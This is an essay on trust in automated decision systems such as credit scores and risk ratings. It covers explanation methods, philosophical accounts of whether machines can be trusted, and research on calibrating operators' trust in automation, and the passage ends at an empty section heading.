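# Trust in automated decision systems and the search for criteria of trustworthy explanation

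## Automated decisions and the demand for explanation

An automated decision system is a computer system that makes a decision about a person or case, or recommends one to a human. Credit scoring is the most familiar use. FICO says that 90 percent of top lenders in the United States use the scores it computes from people's borrowing records. In Germany, the credit bureau SCHUFA rates consumers from 100 to 999 points, and banks, phone companies and mail-order shops check the rating before they agree to a contract. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, cites SCHUFA's figure of about 68 million people on file, nearly the whole adult population. Some lenders automate more than the score. Upstart, an American company that supplies credit models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90 percent of its loans go through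 without its staff intervening.

Courts and hospitals use similar systems. COMPAS, a commercial product used in several US states, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again, and a judge may consult the rating when deciding on bail or a sentence. Hospital triage software sorts patients or their scans by urgency, so that a radiologist sees a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage before a routine one.

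Jasmine Leonard, writing for the RSA, a British charity, objects to the name "automated decision system" on the grounds that these systems only make predictions, which humans then use to decide. This describes bail decisions well enough. It fits loan decisions less well when software compares an applicant's score with a threshold and sends out the answer, because people decide only where to set the threshold.

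### The parties

At least four parties have a stake in such a system. The developer builds it, the operator uses its output, the decision subject is the person whom the decision concerns, and the auditor checks the system or investigates a complaint. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, drew up a finer list of six roles. They separated the person who handles the output from the person who decides on the strength of it, and they added the people whose past records trained the model. Condensed to four roles, three of their cases look like this:

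| | Loan application | Bail hearing | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The lender or an outside software firm | A legal software company | A medical software company and the clinicians who work with it |
| Operator | The lender's staff | The judge or court staff | The doctor |
| Decision subject | The applicant | The defendant | The patient |
| Auditor | A financial regulator or ombudsman | The defendant's lawyers, on appeal | A professional body such as the UK's General Medical Council |

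People in these roles want different things from an explanation. A developer wants to find faults and improve performance. A judge or loan officer needs to know whether a particular output deserves weight in order to make a good decision. An applicant wants to know the reason for a refusal and often how to get a better answer next time, while a defendant may want to contest the decision as discriminatory. These aims can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues noted, for example, that a lender may fear that applicants who understand the system well will game it. The roles can also be hard to assign. In the medical case, they debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient makes the final decision.

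### Learned models and the sources of opacity

A programmer can write a lending rule by hand, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income, and whoever chose that limit can give a reason for it. To build a learned model, a developer instead collects past cases and their outcomes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Upstart (2025) reported that its training data included more than 98 million repayment events. Nobody chooses the weights individually, so the only reason anyone can give for a particular weight is that it improved the fit.

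A model can fit its data well for the wrong reasons. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) recounts a more serious case, in which Amazon developed a model to screen CVs and found in testing that it systematically disadvantaged women, as the industry's own hiring had done. Cases like these are a large part of why people ask how a model reaches its outputs as well as how often it is right.

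A model learned from data can be easier to follow than one written by hand. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* points out that a system of explicit logical rules can grow until no one can trace it. SCHUFA's new score, which began to replace the bureau's older ones in 2026, is based on statistics about past borrowers, but it is calculated from a table of points for twelve criteria. The previous method used about 250 data points. A consumer with no missed payments or insolvency gets 264 points, according to the law firm PwC Legal. On SCHUFA's published scale, time at the current address earns nothing for the first seven months, 63 points in the tenth year and 94 points after twenty years. Anyone with the table and their own data can check the sum. A model that people can follow directly in this way is called interpretable. A model is opaque, or a black box, if people cannot follow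 how it gets from input to output.

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity, and most later writers have kept her division. A system can be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, because the people looking at it lack the expertise to read it, or because it is too large and too unlike human reasoning for anyone to understand.

New York City assigns children to schools with an algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers, and officials choose not to disclose the process to parents. Cofone and Strandburg report that the officials give two reasons, both common elsewhere, which are trade secrets and the fear that people would game the system. They find both reasons weaker than they sound. Disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only if four conditions all hold. The system must use a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about; the disclosed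 facts must concern traits that people can change; changing them must be easy enough to be worthwhile; and the change must raise the score without making the person more deserving of a good result. A borrower who pays off debt after learning that debt counts is not gaming the system, because doing so makes the borrower safer as well as raising the score. When a public body orders a custom-built system, the contract already pays for development, so the developer does not need trade secrecy to recover the cost. Cofone and Strandburg suspect that some decision-makers invoke secrecy to hide bias or poor work.

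Some systems are opaque only to people who lack expertise. A bank's engineers, for example, can read code that means nothing to its customers. But some models contain so many nodes and weights that even a competent expert could never work through them all, although each step is intelligible. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls such systems opaque in practice and distinguishes them from systems that are opaque in principle. On this view, machine learning often brings opacity in principle too, because the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates prediction opacity from learning opacity. Prediction opacity is not knowing why a model gave a certain output, which is the problem a refused applicant faces. Learning opacity is not knowing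 how training came to produce that model, as when a developer wonders why retraining on nearly the same data gave a different one.

How much an explanation can help depends on why a system is opaque. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) argues that explanations can help when the cause is people's lack of expertise or the system's size, but that secrecy is harder to overcome and that in some cases nobody would want to overcome it. Size is also a weaker excuse than it appears, because even when no human can follow a model, its owner can publish what data went into it, what the developers told it to optimise and how often it errs for different groups. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that technical opacity is often overstated.

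### A refused loan

A fictitious example makes the basic kinds of explanation easier to compare. A bank uses a machine learning model to score applications for personal loans and approves those that score at least 0.50. One applicant scores 0.41, so the bank refuses the loan.

The bank could explain the refusal with a feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output:

| Component | Contribution |
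|---|---|
| Base, before any facts about this applicant | 0.55 |
| Income | −0.03 |
| Debt ratio | −0.13 |
| Time at address | +0.02 |
| Score | 0.41 |

The bank could instead offer a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the decision. The applicant's debt ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments, is 0.45. The explanation would be that a ratio of 0.38 would have given a score of 0.50. Or the bank could hand over the model itself, with every weight and the rule for combining them.

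The attribution shows the applicant that debt accounted for most of the reduction in the score. Removing the −0.13 for debt would raise the sum to 0.54, above the line, while removing the −0.03 for income would raise it only to 0.44. But the table does not show how far the debt ratio would have to fall. The counterfactual gives that target but leaves out nearly everything else. An applicant who receives only the counterfactual does not learn that income also counted against the application, or whether some other change, such as a higher income, would have worked too.

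Both of these explanations concern a single application, so an auditor cannot use either to find out whether the bank treats women and men alike. The model is more useful for that purpose, since the auditor can run thousands of applications through it. How useful it is to the applicant depends on its form. An applicant can work out the attribution and the counterfactual unaided from a short table of points, but cannot use a model made of millions of weights, even though it contains a complete account of the refusal.

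With an opaque model, attributions and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has produced its score. A common technique is to feed the model altered versions of the application and record how the score changes. The resulting explanation may not match what the model did. This risk does not arise with an interpretable model whose points the applicant can add up.

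### The claim that explanation brings trust

Many researchers, companies and public bodies hold that explanations of this sort are what make automated decisions trustworthy. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer et al., 2021) cites more than sixty publications that connect the two, including one that states, "In order for humans to trust black-box methods, we need explainability". The reasoning is that people have grounds to trust a system if they can see how it arrives at its outputs and the process resembles what they would expect of a good decision. Some of the cited writers are more cautious and promise only "appropriate" trust, since an explanation might also lower people's trust in a system.

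The claim conflates trust with trustworthiness, which Kästner and colleagues distinguish. Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is the property that makes a system deserve trust. A judge may trust a racist risk score, and a nervous driver may distrust a navigation system that never fails. An explanation that increased trust in the racist score would make matters worse.

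SCHUFA describes its new score as the first completely transparent credit score in the world, so it is a test of whether openness satisfies people. Complaints reached German consumer advice centres within weeks. One man with more than 300,000 euros in liquid assets and no debts objected to a score of 695. Others had asked which factors lay behind a drop in their rating and received only general remarks about the method. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA's answer is that people who moved recently run into payment difficulties more often, but the complainant wanted to know why that should count against someone who pays every bill. vzbv selected these cases because they were striking, so they do not show how common such complaints are. They do show that some people want something a table of points does not supply. Only about a quarter of the companies that used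 the older scores had switched to the new one when SCHUFA last gave a figure, with half expected to have done so by the end of 2026. Someone turned down by a shop may therefore be studying a transparent score that played no part in the refusal.

### What a criterion would have to be

If only some explanations are good enough to support trust, a test that identifies them would help. Capone and Bertolaso (2020), in *A Philosophical Approach for a Human-centered Explainable AI*, observed that explicit, discrete and general criteria of explainability are not easy to provide, especially where trust is at issue. They did not define the three adjectives, but each has a natural meaning. An explicit criterion is written down, so that people can apply it without relying on an expert's intuition. A discrete criterion gives a yes or no answer. A general criterion applies across systems, users and purposes,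 to the triage software as well as the loan decision.

The bank's rule, "Approve if the score is at least 0.50", is explicit and discrete but not general, because it covers only one bank's loans. A score of at least 0.50 is necessary for approval, because no application below it succeeds, and sufficient, because every application at or above it succeeds. Philosophers write such a rule with the phrase "if and only if". A full criterion for explanation would need the same form, with a list of conditions such that an algorithm is explainable enough to trust if and only if it meets them all. A regulator with only necessary conditions could reject systems that fail them but could not approve any, while one with only sufficient conditions could approve systems that meet them but could not judge the rest.

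Kästner and colleagues define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing so if they came to believe it. An explanation can supply that justification. The definition is fully general, but Kästner and colleagues deliberately left "works properly" vague, so two auditors could apply it to the same hiring system and disagree. Auditors would seldom disagree about a test such as "the decision subject can recompute the score by hand", but that test is much less general. It suits scoring by a table of points and has little to do with what a radiologist needs from software that sorts scans.

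Banks, regulators and applicants have different practical reasons for wanting a criterion. A bank has to choose a model before it knows who will complain, and a written test would let it check in advance whether it may use a more accurate but opaque one. A regulator supervises many lenders and needs inspectors in different offices to reach the same verdict on the same system. The applicant with the score of 0.41 wants a standard to hold the bank to. Laws in several places already give people a right to some explanation, but if nobody has settled what an adequate one contains, the bank can send the table, the counterfactual or a paragraph of general remarks and claim to have explained its decision.

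## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

Someone who sets an alarm clock and goes to sleep relies on it, because they act on the expectation that it will ring and will be late for work if it does not. Nobody disputes that loan officers can rely on scoring models in the same sense, but philosophers disagree about whether people can also trust machines, and the answer affects what an explanation is for. An officer who merely relies on the model needs to know how often it forecasts defaults correctly. If trust requires something more, such as good intentions on the machine's part, then an account of how the debt ratio lowered a score may be irrelevant to whether the officer can trust the model.

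### Reliance, trust and betrayal

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus a further factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*. The usual test for that factor comes from Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper set the terms of the modern debate. Baier observed that people whose trust fails can feel betrayed, or at least let down, while people who merely relied on something, such as an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. People can also merely rely on a person. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, gives the stock example of Immanuel Kant, whose daily walk was so regular that the people of Königsberg supposedly arranged parts of their day around it. If Kant had stayed at home one afternoon, they would have had no complaint, because he had never undertaken to keep time for them.

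Baier proposed that goodwill distinguishes trust from mere reliance. On this view, to trust people is to rely on them to act out of goodwill, and we feel betrayed when we find selfishness or indifference instead. Critics replied that a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Onora O'Neill added that a patient may trust a doctor because the doctor is professional, without expecting any goodwill.

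Karen Jones gave the goodwill view its most exact form in 1996. She defined trust as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence in the matter at hand, together with the expectation that the thought of being counted on will move that person directly and favourably. This expectation explains why people sometimes resent being trusted, since they may mind being counted on even though they don't mind being thought to have goodwill. Jones later abandoned the account. If goodwill means friendly feeling, people often trust without it, and if it also covers traits such as conscientiousness, it becomes a catch-all for any positive motive.

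Katherine Hawley (2014) explained trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Hawley used "commitment" broadly, so a role can confer one, even one the person doesn't welcome. People are trustworthy in some respect if they meet their commitment, whatever their motive. Suppose someone cooks dinner every night but has made it clear that they are not committing to do so. Their partner can rely on the dinner but has no grounds for feeling betrayed without it. Andrew Kirton's counterexample is a shipwrecked sailor in the water who trusted naval rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The rescuers saved the officers first, and the sailor felt betrayed even though they had kept their commitment.

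A third group of philosophers holds that something in the truster distinguishes trust from reliance. Margaret Urban Walker holds that people who trust have normative expectations, meaning that they expect others to act as they should and hold them responsible if they do not. Failing to meet a normative expectation is a wrong of some kind and can therefore amount to betrayal, whereas a prediction can turn out false without anyone having done wrong. Hawley objected that such theories tend to lack an account of when people are entitled to these expectations.

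On the rational-choice account, also known as the risk-assessment view, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low enough. The trusted person can have any motive, as long as it lasts. Critics usually object that this describes a judgement of reliability and gives no reason to call it trust.

### The argument against trusting machines

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission proposed that trustworthy AI requires every actor and process around a system to be trustworthy, including the technology itself. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that this was a mistake about what trust is. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes had reached a more guarded conclusion in 2010. In a passage that Durán and Pozzi (2025) quote in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, they wrote that any usable notion of trustworthy technology would have to depart significantly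 from trustworthiness between persons. The argument can be set out in five premises:

1. To trust something is to rely on it with a further factor present, and the mark of that factor is that failure can be a betrayal.
2. The factor is either goodwill towards the truster or a responsibility to do what the truster may rightly expect.
3. Goodwill takes a capacity to care, and responsibility takes a moral agent whom people can blame.
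4. AI systems do not care about anything and are not fit objects of blame.
5. The rational-choice account asks for neither goodwill nor responsibility, but what it describes is only reliance.

People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan accepts that AI meets the less demanding conditions of trust. People can be confident in a self-driving car, the car can be competent to drive, and its passengers are vulnerable to it. But the car has no stake in the outcome. In Ryan's view, programming a system to imitate an emotional reaction does not make anything matter to it.

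*Hinge trust* (Coliva 2025) gives counterexamples to the betrayal test in the first premise. A parent asks her daughter to put water on for pasta before guests arrive, and trusts her to do it. The daughter forgets, and dinner is ten minutes late. Resentment would be absurd, even though the parent trusted her. Conversely, a demanding parent may feel betrayed by a child's poor marks without ever having trusted the child to get good ones. Ryan's evidence for the test is also less clear than it seems. It comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to hospital. Tavani reports feeling let down by the robot but thinks it would be unfair to call this betrayal. Since Baier's wording was "betrayed, or at least let down", the case could count on either side.

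The choice between goodwill and responsibility is also too narrow. Ryan describes an employer who treats female staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions, and concludes that they can rely on him but not trust him. Walker, however, lists fear of penalties among the motives compatible with trustworthiness, and on Hawley's account the employer's motive would not matter if he kept his commitments. A system would then not need feelings to be trusted, but it would still need to be capable of having commitments. An alarm clock is connected to a commitment only through the company that guaranteed it.

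Some philosophers argue that AI has agency. In *Intentional machines*, a 2022 defence of trust in medical AI, Starke and colleagues attribute to AI systems a minimal agency that requires no beliefs or desires. They compare these systems to the Berlin key, which its user cannot take out of the lock without locking the door, so that the key helps to enforce a rule. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency could support responsibility. The comparison is also too broad, since an alarm clock that gets a household out of bed would have agency too. This would remove the contrast between clocks and people that the theory of trust was meant to explain.

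Jones is more open to the possibility than the quotations in this debate suggest. Jones wrote that people can rely on an old car but can only trust things that have wills, yet allowed that artificial agents could be trusted as well as natural ones. This view excludes machinery but leaves open whether a computer system might count as an agent. Ryan also limits the argument to "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks, and sets general systems aside as speculative. Present-day conversational assistants are far more general than the systems Ryan had in mind. But being able to do more tasks is no evidence that a system cares about the people it serves, so these assistants challenge Ryan's definition of AI more than they challenge the fourth premise.

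The claim that rational-choice trust is mere reliance depends on the assumption that trust must leave room for betrayal. Nickel, Franssen and Kroes rejected the rational-choice account because it cannot explain why blame or a feeling of betrayal is appropriate when trust fails. Their objection gives someone who rejects that assumption no reason to deny that rational-choice trust is trust.

Ryan also argues that people should not speak of trusting AI, because it lets companies shift blame to their products. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had claimed that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan answers that it would be absurd for a car maker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car's software made the decision. One can agree with Ryan about the car maker and still think that passengers trust the car, since whom to blame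 and whom to trust are separate questions. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues criticise, on practical grounds, public bodies and companies that see a "public trust deficit" in medical AI and try to fix it. They argue that trust is at best an ineffective foundation for the public's relationship with the technology, and may be an inappropriate one.

### Trust in objects

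*Trust in Technological Systems* (Nickel, 2011) tries to define a notion of trust that fits technology. On this account, a person trusts an artefact when they willingly stake something of value on its performance and think both that relying on that performance is worthwhile and that they are entitled to do so. This entitlement is stronger than a prediction but weaker than a right against another person. People express it when they say that a word processor is *supposed* to save the document. Nickel illustrates it with a coin. Someone who bets on heads and gets tails has no ground for anger at the coin, but someone whose coin fails to register in a vending machine does, because registering is part of what coins are for. Failures of artefacts make people angry, whereas they should leave people puzzled if people only made predictions about artefacts. Nickel concludes that the richer attitude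 exists, but leaves open whether it is ultimately legitimate.

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen argues that to trust something is to rely on it while putting the question of its reliability out of mind. A person walking on pavement trusts the ground. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, the same person still has to rely on the ground but doesn't trust it, and so tests each step. Trust in this sense is a general disposition, and a moment's doubt can interrupt it without ending it.

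Nguyen's best-known example is the climbing rope. A climber can inspect an old rope carefully and still trust it, because the trust begins when the inspection ends and the climber's attention turns to the rock. If the rope then fails, Nguyen says, climbers feel something sharper than disappointment. On Nguyen's account, people use the unquestioning attitude to make outside things part of their own agency, so the failure of such a thing feels like betrayal by one's own hands or memory. The online calendar fits this account even better than the rope, because people who trust their calendar go to the listed place at the listed time, and it has taken over a job that memory used to do. Nguyen does not suggest that a calendar deserves moral criticism, and offers this as one form of trust alongside the trust people have in each other.

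Kant's walk is a problem for Nguyen's account, which implies that the people of Königsberg trusted Kant if they stopped thinking about whether he would appear, even though they had no claim on him. Viehoff notes that there may also be opposite cases, in which someone seems to trust another person while still checking on them. Both objections are stronger against a general theory of trust than against Nguyen's claim to have found one form of trust among several.

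A related account defines trust by reduced checking alone, without requiring an unquestioning attitude. In 2020 Andrea Ferrario and colleagues defined "simple trust" as willingness to rely on something for a goal while planning not to gather or process further information about its abilities. Durán and Pozzi ask why forgoing checks should make reliance anything more than reliance, since people rely on many things they never check.

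*Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) treats trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has to some degree, rather than as a separate relation. Trust rises as the user puts fewer resources into monitoring the system and becomes more confident of success. Ferrario imagines a lung specialist, Bob, who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, but he also reads its documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has had an engineer build a special interface. He relies on the system as well as his colleagues do but trusts it less. The account makes trust measurable in experiments and applies to any machine. Its drawback is that someone who deeply distrusts a system but has to use it still counts as trusting it a little.

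Coliva reverses the usual order of explanation by placing trust before reasons. All trust, on this account, is "hinge trust", an unquestioning reliance that can attach to people, senses, textbooks or tools. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares certain propositions to the hinges on which a door turns. For example, nobody establishes that the earth has existed for a very long time before studying history, since all historical evidence takes it for granted. Children accept such propositions from adults before they can assess whether the adults are reliable, and they gain the means to assess anyone only through that acceptance. Goodwill and commitment may accompany trust but are not part of it. Coliva also rejects Nguyen's distinction between trusting and relying. On this view, someone who drives a faulty car because there is no other way to get to work neither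 trusts the car nor relies on it to run properly, but only makes use of it.

Hinge trust plausibly explains how people become able to judge reliability at all. It gives little guidance about a new loan model, because adults who encounter one already have ways of checking it. Coliva grants that when the stakes are high, it may be wise to begin with neither trust nor distrust and to trust only after finding out that the other party deserves it.

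### The people behind the machine

Another response, defended by Margit Sutrop, is that people who speak of trusting an AI system are really trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Ryan accepts that such trust is possible. For example, Ryan says that eBay users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

Nickel objects that this view mistakes what people depend on. A driver who turns the key in a Honda relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee fires it. If people can only trust something to do what they could rely on it to do, the driver cannot be trusting Honda's employees to start the car. Nguyen adds that climbers deciding whether to use an old rope care little about the manufacturer's intentions, because their safety depends on how worn that rope is. The makers of a learned model also may not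 understand it well enough to answer for everything it does.

These objections show that trust in the makers cannot replace a judgement about the machine, but not that people trust the machine in the full sense. A driver can rely on the ignition to fire and trust Honda to have tested it and to recall the car if it is dangerous, and either can be misplaced without the other. Nickel proposed a mixed view along these lines in 2022, in which a doctor who lets an AI system settle part of a decision expects the system to work as it should, while its designers have the moral obligation to make sure that it does. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whom or what the doctor trusts, but the doctor may have one attitude to the system and another to its designers.

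Whether the people behind a system deserve trust depends on the theory of trust. Russell Hardin argued that people are trustworthy when their interest in continuing a relationship leads them to take the other party's interests into account. A bank has such an interest in borrowers it wants to keep, but much less in an applicant it has just turned down.

### Four machines

Durán and Pozzi found that views on what trust in AI is differ strongly, and that its defenders agree only that the system must be reliable to some degree. In December 2025 Ferrario called it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate was still going on, and added that experiments on people's trust in AI had not produced consistent evidence either. The table applies each account to four machines and shows who or what people could trust, if anything.

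| Account of trust | Alarm clock | Autopilot | Loan model | Conversational assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational choice | The clock, if it has rung on time | The autopilot, on its safety record | The model, if its forecasts have held up | The assistant, on topics where it has done well |
| Goodwill | Nothing | Nothing in the machine | Nothing in the model | The assistant only if it can care about the user |
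| Commitment | The maker, if it gave a guarantee | The maker and the airline | The bank | The company, and the assistant only if it can bind itself |
| Normative expectations | The maker | The maker, the airline and the crew | The bank | The company |
| Entitlement (Nickel) | The clock, to ring | The autopilot, to hold its course | The model, to forecast default | The assistant, as far as it has a definite function |
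| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | The clock, for an owner who sleeps soundly | The autopilot, for passengers who never think of it | The model, for an officer who passes on its scores unexamined | The assistant, for a user who no longer checks its answers |
| Degree of reliance (Ferrario) | The clock, usually to a high degree | The autopilot, less so for a watchful crew | The model, less so for an officer who reviews each file | The assistant, less so for a user who looks things up |
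| Hinge trust (Coliva) | The clock, by default | The autopilot, for most passengers | The model, perhaps only after checks | The assistant, perhaps only after checks |
| Designers and institutions | The maker | The maker, the airline and its regulator | The bank and its software supplier | The company |

Two people on the same flight can rely on the autopilot when only one of them trusts it. A pilot whose job is to watch the instruments relies on the autopilot without taking the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen calls trust, while a passenger asleep in row 20 has taken that attitude completely. The pilot's lack of trust is no criticism of the autopilot, and because the pilot keeps checking the instruments, it may be one of the passenger's better reasons for trusting the autopilot.

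The conversational assistant is the hardest case, because it produces sentences that people use to show goodwill and make commitments, such as "I'm glad you asked" or "I promise to keep this short". On the goodwill account, the friendly sentence is irrelevant to trust unless something in the system cares. Hawley's account, however, requires no inner motive. If printing the words of a promise were enough to create a commitment, an assistant that kept its answer short would be trustworthy in that respect. But if the assistant breaks its promise, there is no apology or compensation that it both owes and could give, and a user with a serious complaint has to take it to the company.

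Viehoff suggests that choosing between accounts of trust depends partly on which concept would be most useful. A good concept should separate trust from reliance, show how trust can be rational, account for the feelings that follow a breach, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff thinks that either a concept restricted to agents or a wider one would serve if everyone knowingly used the same one. In practice people do not, so each choice has costs. For example, talk of trusting AI may help companies to sell products that need regulating. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, also warns against concluding that people trust the AI they use every day. As Viehoff reports the argument, trust has a function that is absent there, because placing trust in other people can motivate them to come through, while an artefact such as an alarm clock does not respond to being trusted.

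If nobody can trust a loan model, nobody can distrust it either, a drawback of the restricted concept that its defenders have mostly overlooked. Distrusting someone means finding fault with them, whereas people may choose not to rely on a busy colleague without implying anything bad about the colleague. On Ryan's view, a refused applicant who says "I don't trust that model" would be confused. Ryan could tell the applicant to distrust the bank instead, which is good advice when the bank has been careless or dishonest. It is less satisfactory when the fault lies in a pattern the model learned in training that nobody at the bank intended or noticed.

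### What an explanation would have to reveal

On the rational-choice account, an explanation has to reveal the system's competence. The attribution for the refused applicant does this poorly because it shows how the system reached the score but not whether people with such scores go on to default. A loan officer would learn more from comparing past forecasts with what borrowers did. An attribution becomes useful when it exposes a reason to expect failure, as when it shows that a classifier mistook a dog for a wolf because it was responding to the snow. On Nickel's entitlement account, an explanation has to reveal competence and also state what the system is for.

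If trust requires goodwill, the explanation has to reveal a motive. The model has none, so the explanation would have to be about the bank, especially the goal it set for the model. One bank might train its model to find borrowers who will repay comfortably, and another to find those who will pay the most in late fees. Both models could come with a clear table of how much each input contributed to the decision, but the applicant would have reason to trust only the first bank.

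A commitment account requires comparing what the bank has promised with what the system does. Suppose the bank has told its customers that it considers only their finances. The attribution of +0.02 to time at address is then evidence of a breach, even though it helped the applicant. To check a commitment to treat women and men alike, an auditor would need the model itself.

Normative expectations go beyond anything the bank has promised, and an explanation that meets them has to be a justification. SCHUFA's statistics about people who move did not justify anything to the customer who asked about their flat, because accuracy cannot settle whether a rule is fair. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that reportedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95 percent accuracy. A judge who sentenced people based on the curve of their nose would violate their right to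 due process, no matter how often the network was correct.

On Nguyen's and Coliva's accounts, trust does not require an explanation to reveal anything, at least while the trust lasts. A loan officer who studies the attribution for every application is still questioning the model. Explanations could still matter before trust is established, as inspecting a rope matters before a climb. On Ferrario's account, the time Bob spends on the documentation counts as monitoring and so lowers his trust on that occasion, but what he learns may justify less checking later. Whether questioning and trusting really conflict bears on whether trust needs explanations at all, which is a separate problem.

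Someone whose trust is in the people behind the system may find it more useful to know who tested it, who looks into complaints and who can reverse a decision than to know how the model works. The applicant with the score of 0.41 could not learn any of these facts from the attribution or the counterfactual.

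## When trust in a system is calibrated and when it is warranted

In the 1980s, well before most of the philosophical debate about trusting AI, researchers began to study how much operators of automated plants trust their equipment. They cared more about whether this attitude matches the machine's reliability than about what to call it. A loan officer who expects a scoring model to be right nine times in ten, when it is right six times in ten, has a problem whether the expectation is called trust or only reliance.

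### Operators and automation

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that extensive research followed Muir's 1987 model of how people adjust their trust in decision aids. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) reported two experiments in which operators supervised a simulated industrial process and could run it automatically or by hand. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. They used the automation when they trusted it and ran the process by hand when they distrusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the system's overall performance.

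A harmless fault can be a sign that a harmful one is coming, so the operators' distrust after harmless faults may have been justified. Whether it was excessive depends on how often harmful faults follow harmless ones. Their distrust spread between functions of the same component but not to other components.

Muir and Moray also found that trust rested first on faith, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates at a simulated pasteurising plant and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. This is evidence against the sequence more than against the link between trust and apparent competence, because dependability concerns how well the equipment works.

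Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the field's terms for the ways people and automation fail together. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it. Disuse is the failure to use automation that would have helped. Abuse is the automation of a task by designers or managers without due regard for how people will then perform, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

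Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which designers often underestimate because they overlook how rare the danger is. Suppose one check in a thousand involves a fault, and an alarm detects 99 percent of faults and sounds falsely in only 1 percent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 real faults and give 999 false alarms. An operator who expects any given alarm to be false is right about ten times in eleven. But an accurate estimate of a system's reliability is not enough to decide how to act on its output. Ignoring the alarm may still be a bad decision, because a missed fault can do far more harm than ten unnecessary inspections.

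### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, and it depends on more than trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

A person's trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is called overtrust and may lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of them may lead to disuse.

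Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose four scoring models are right in 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent of cases, and an officer expects them to be right in 72, 74, 76 and 78 percent. The officer's average estimate, 75 percent, equals the models' true average, but the officer overtrusts the worst model by 12 points and undertrusts the best by 12. Yang and Hölttä-Otto found a similar pattern with a memory aid, according to Robohub's *building better trust between humans and machines*. Participants tended to undertrust very reliable aids and overtrust very unreliable ones, although their trust matched the aids' reliability more closely with experience.

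Specificity describes what a person's trust is attached to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts each function or mode of a system according to how well it works. An officer might rely on a model's scores for salaried applicants but double-check its scores for the self-employed. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. The officer might become more cautious at the start of a recession that the model's training data did not cover.

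Judging whether a person's trust is calibrated requires putting trust and capability on one scale and deciding how large a mismatch to accept. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for systems with AI components, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the user's trust. If the difference is larger than a threshold in either direction, the user overtrusts or undertrusts the system. For example, if the user's trust is 0.80 and the system's trustworthiness is 0.70, the user is well calibrated under a threshold of 0.15 but overtrusts the system under a threshold of 0.05. The designer chooses the threshold and should set it lower where the risk is higher.

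Experiments seldom measure the mismatch so directly. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveyed 96 studies and found that the most common method was to check whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. The officer with the four models ranked all of them correctly and so would pass that test.

### Performance, process and purpose

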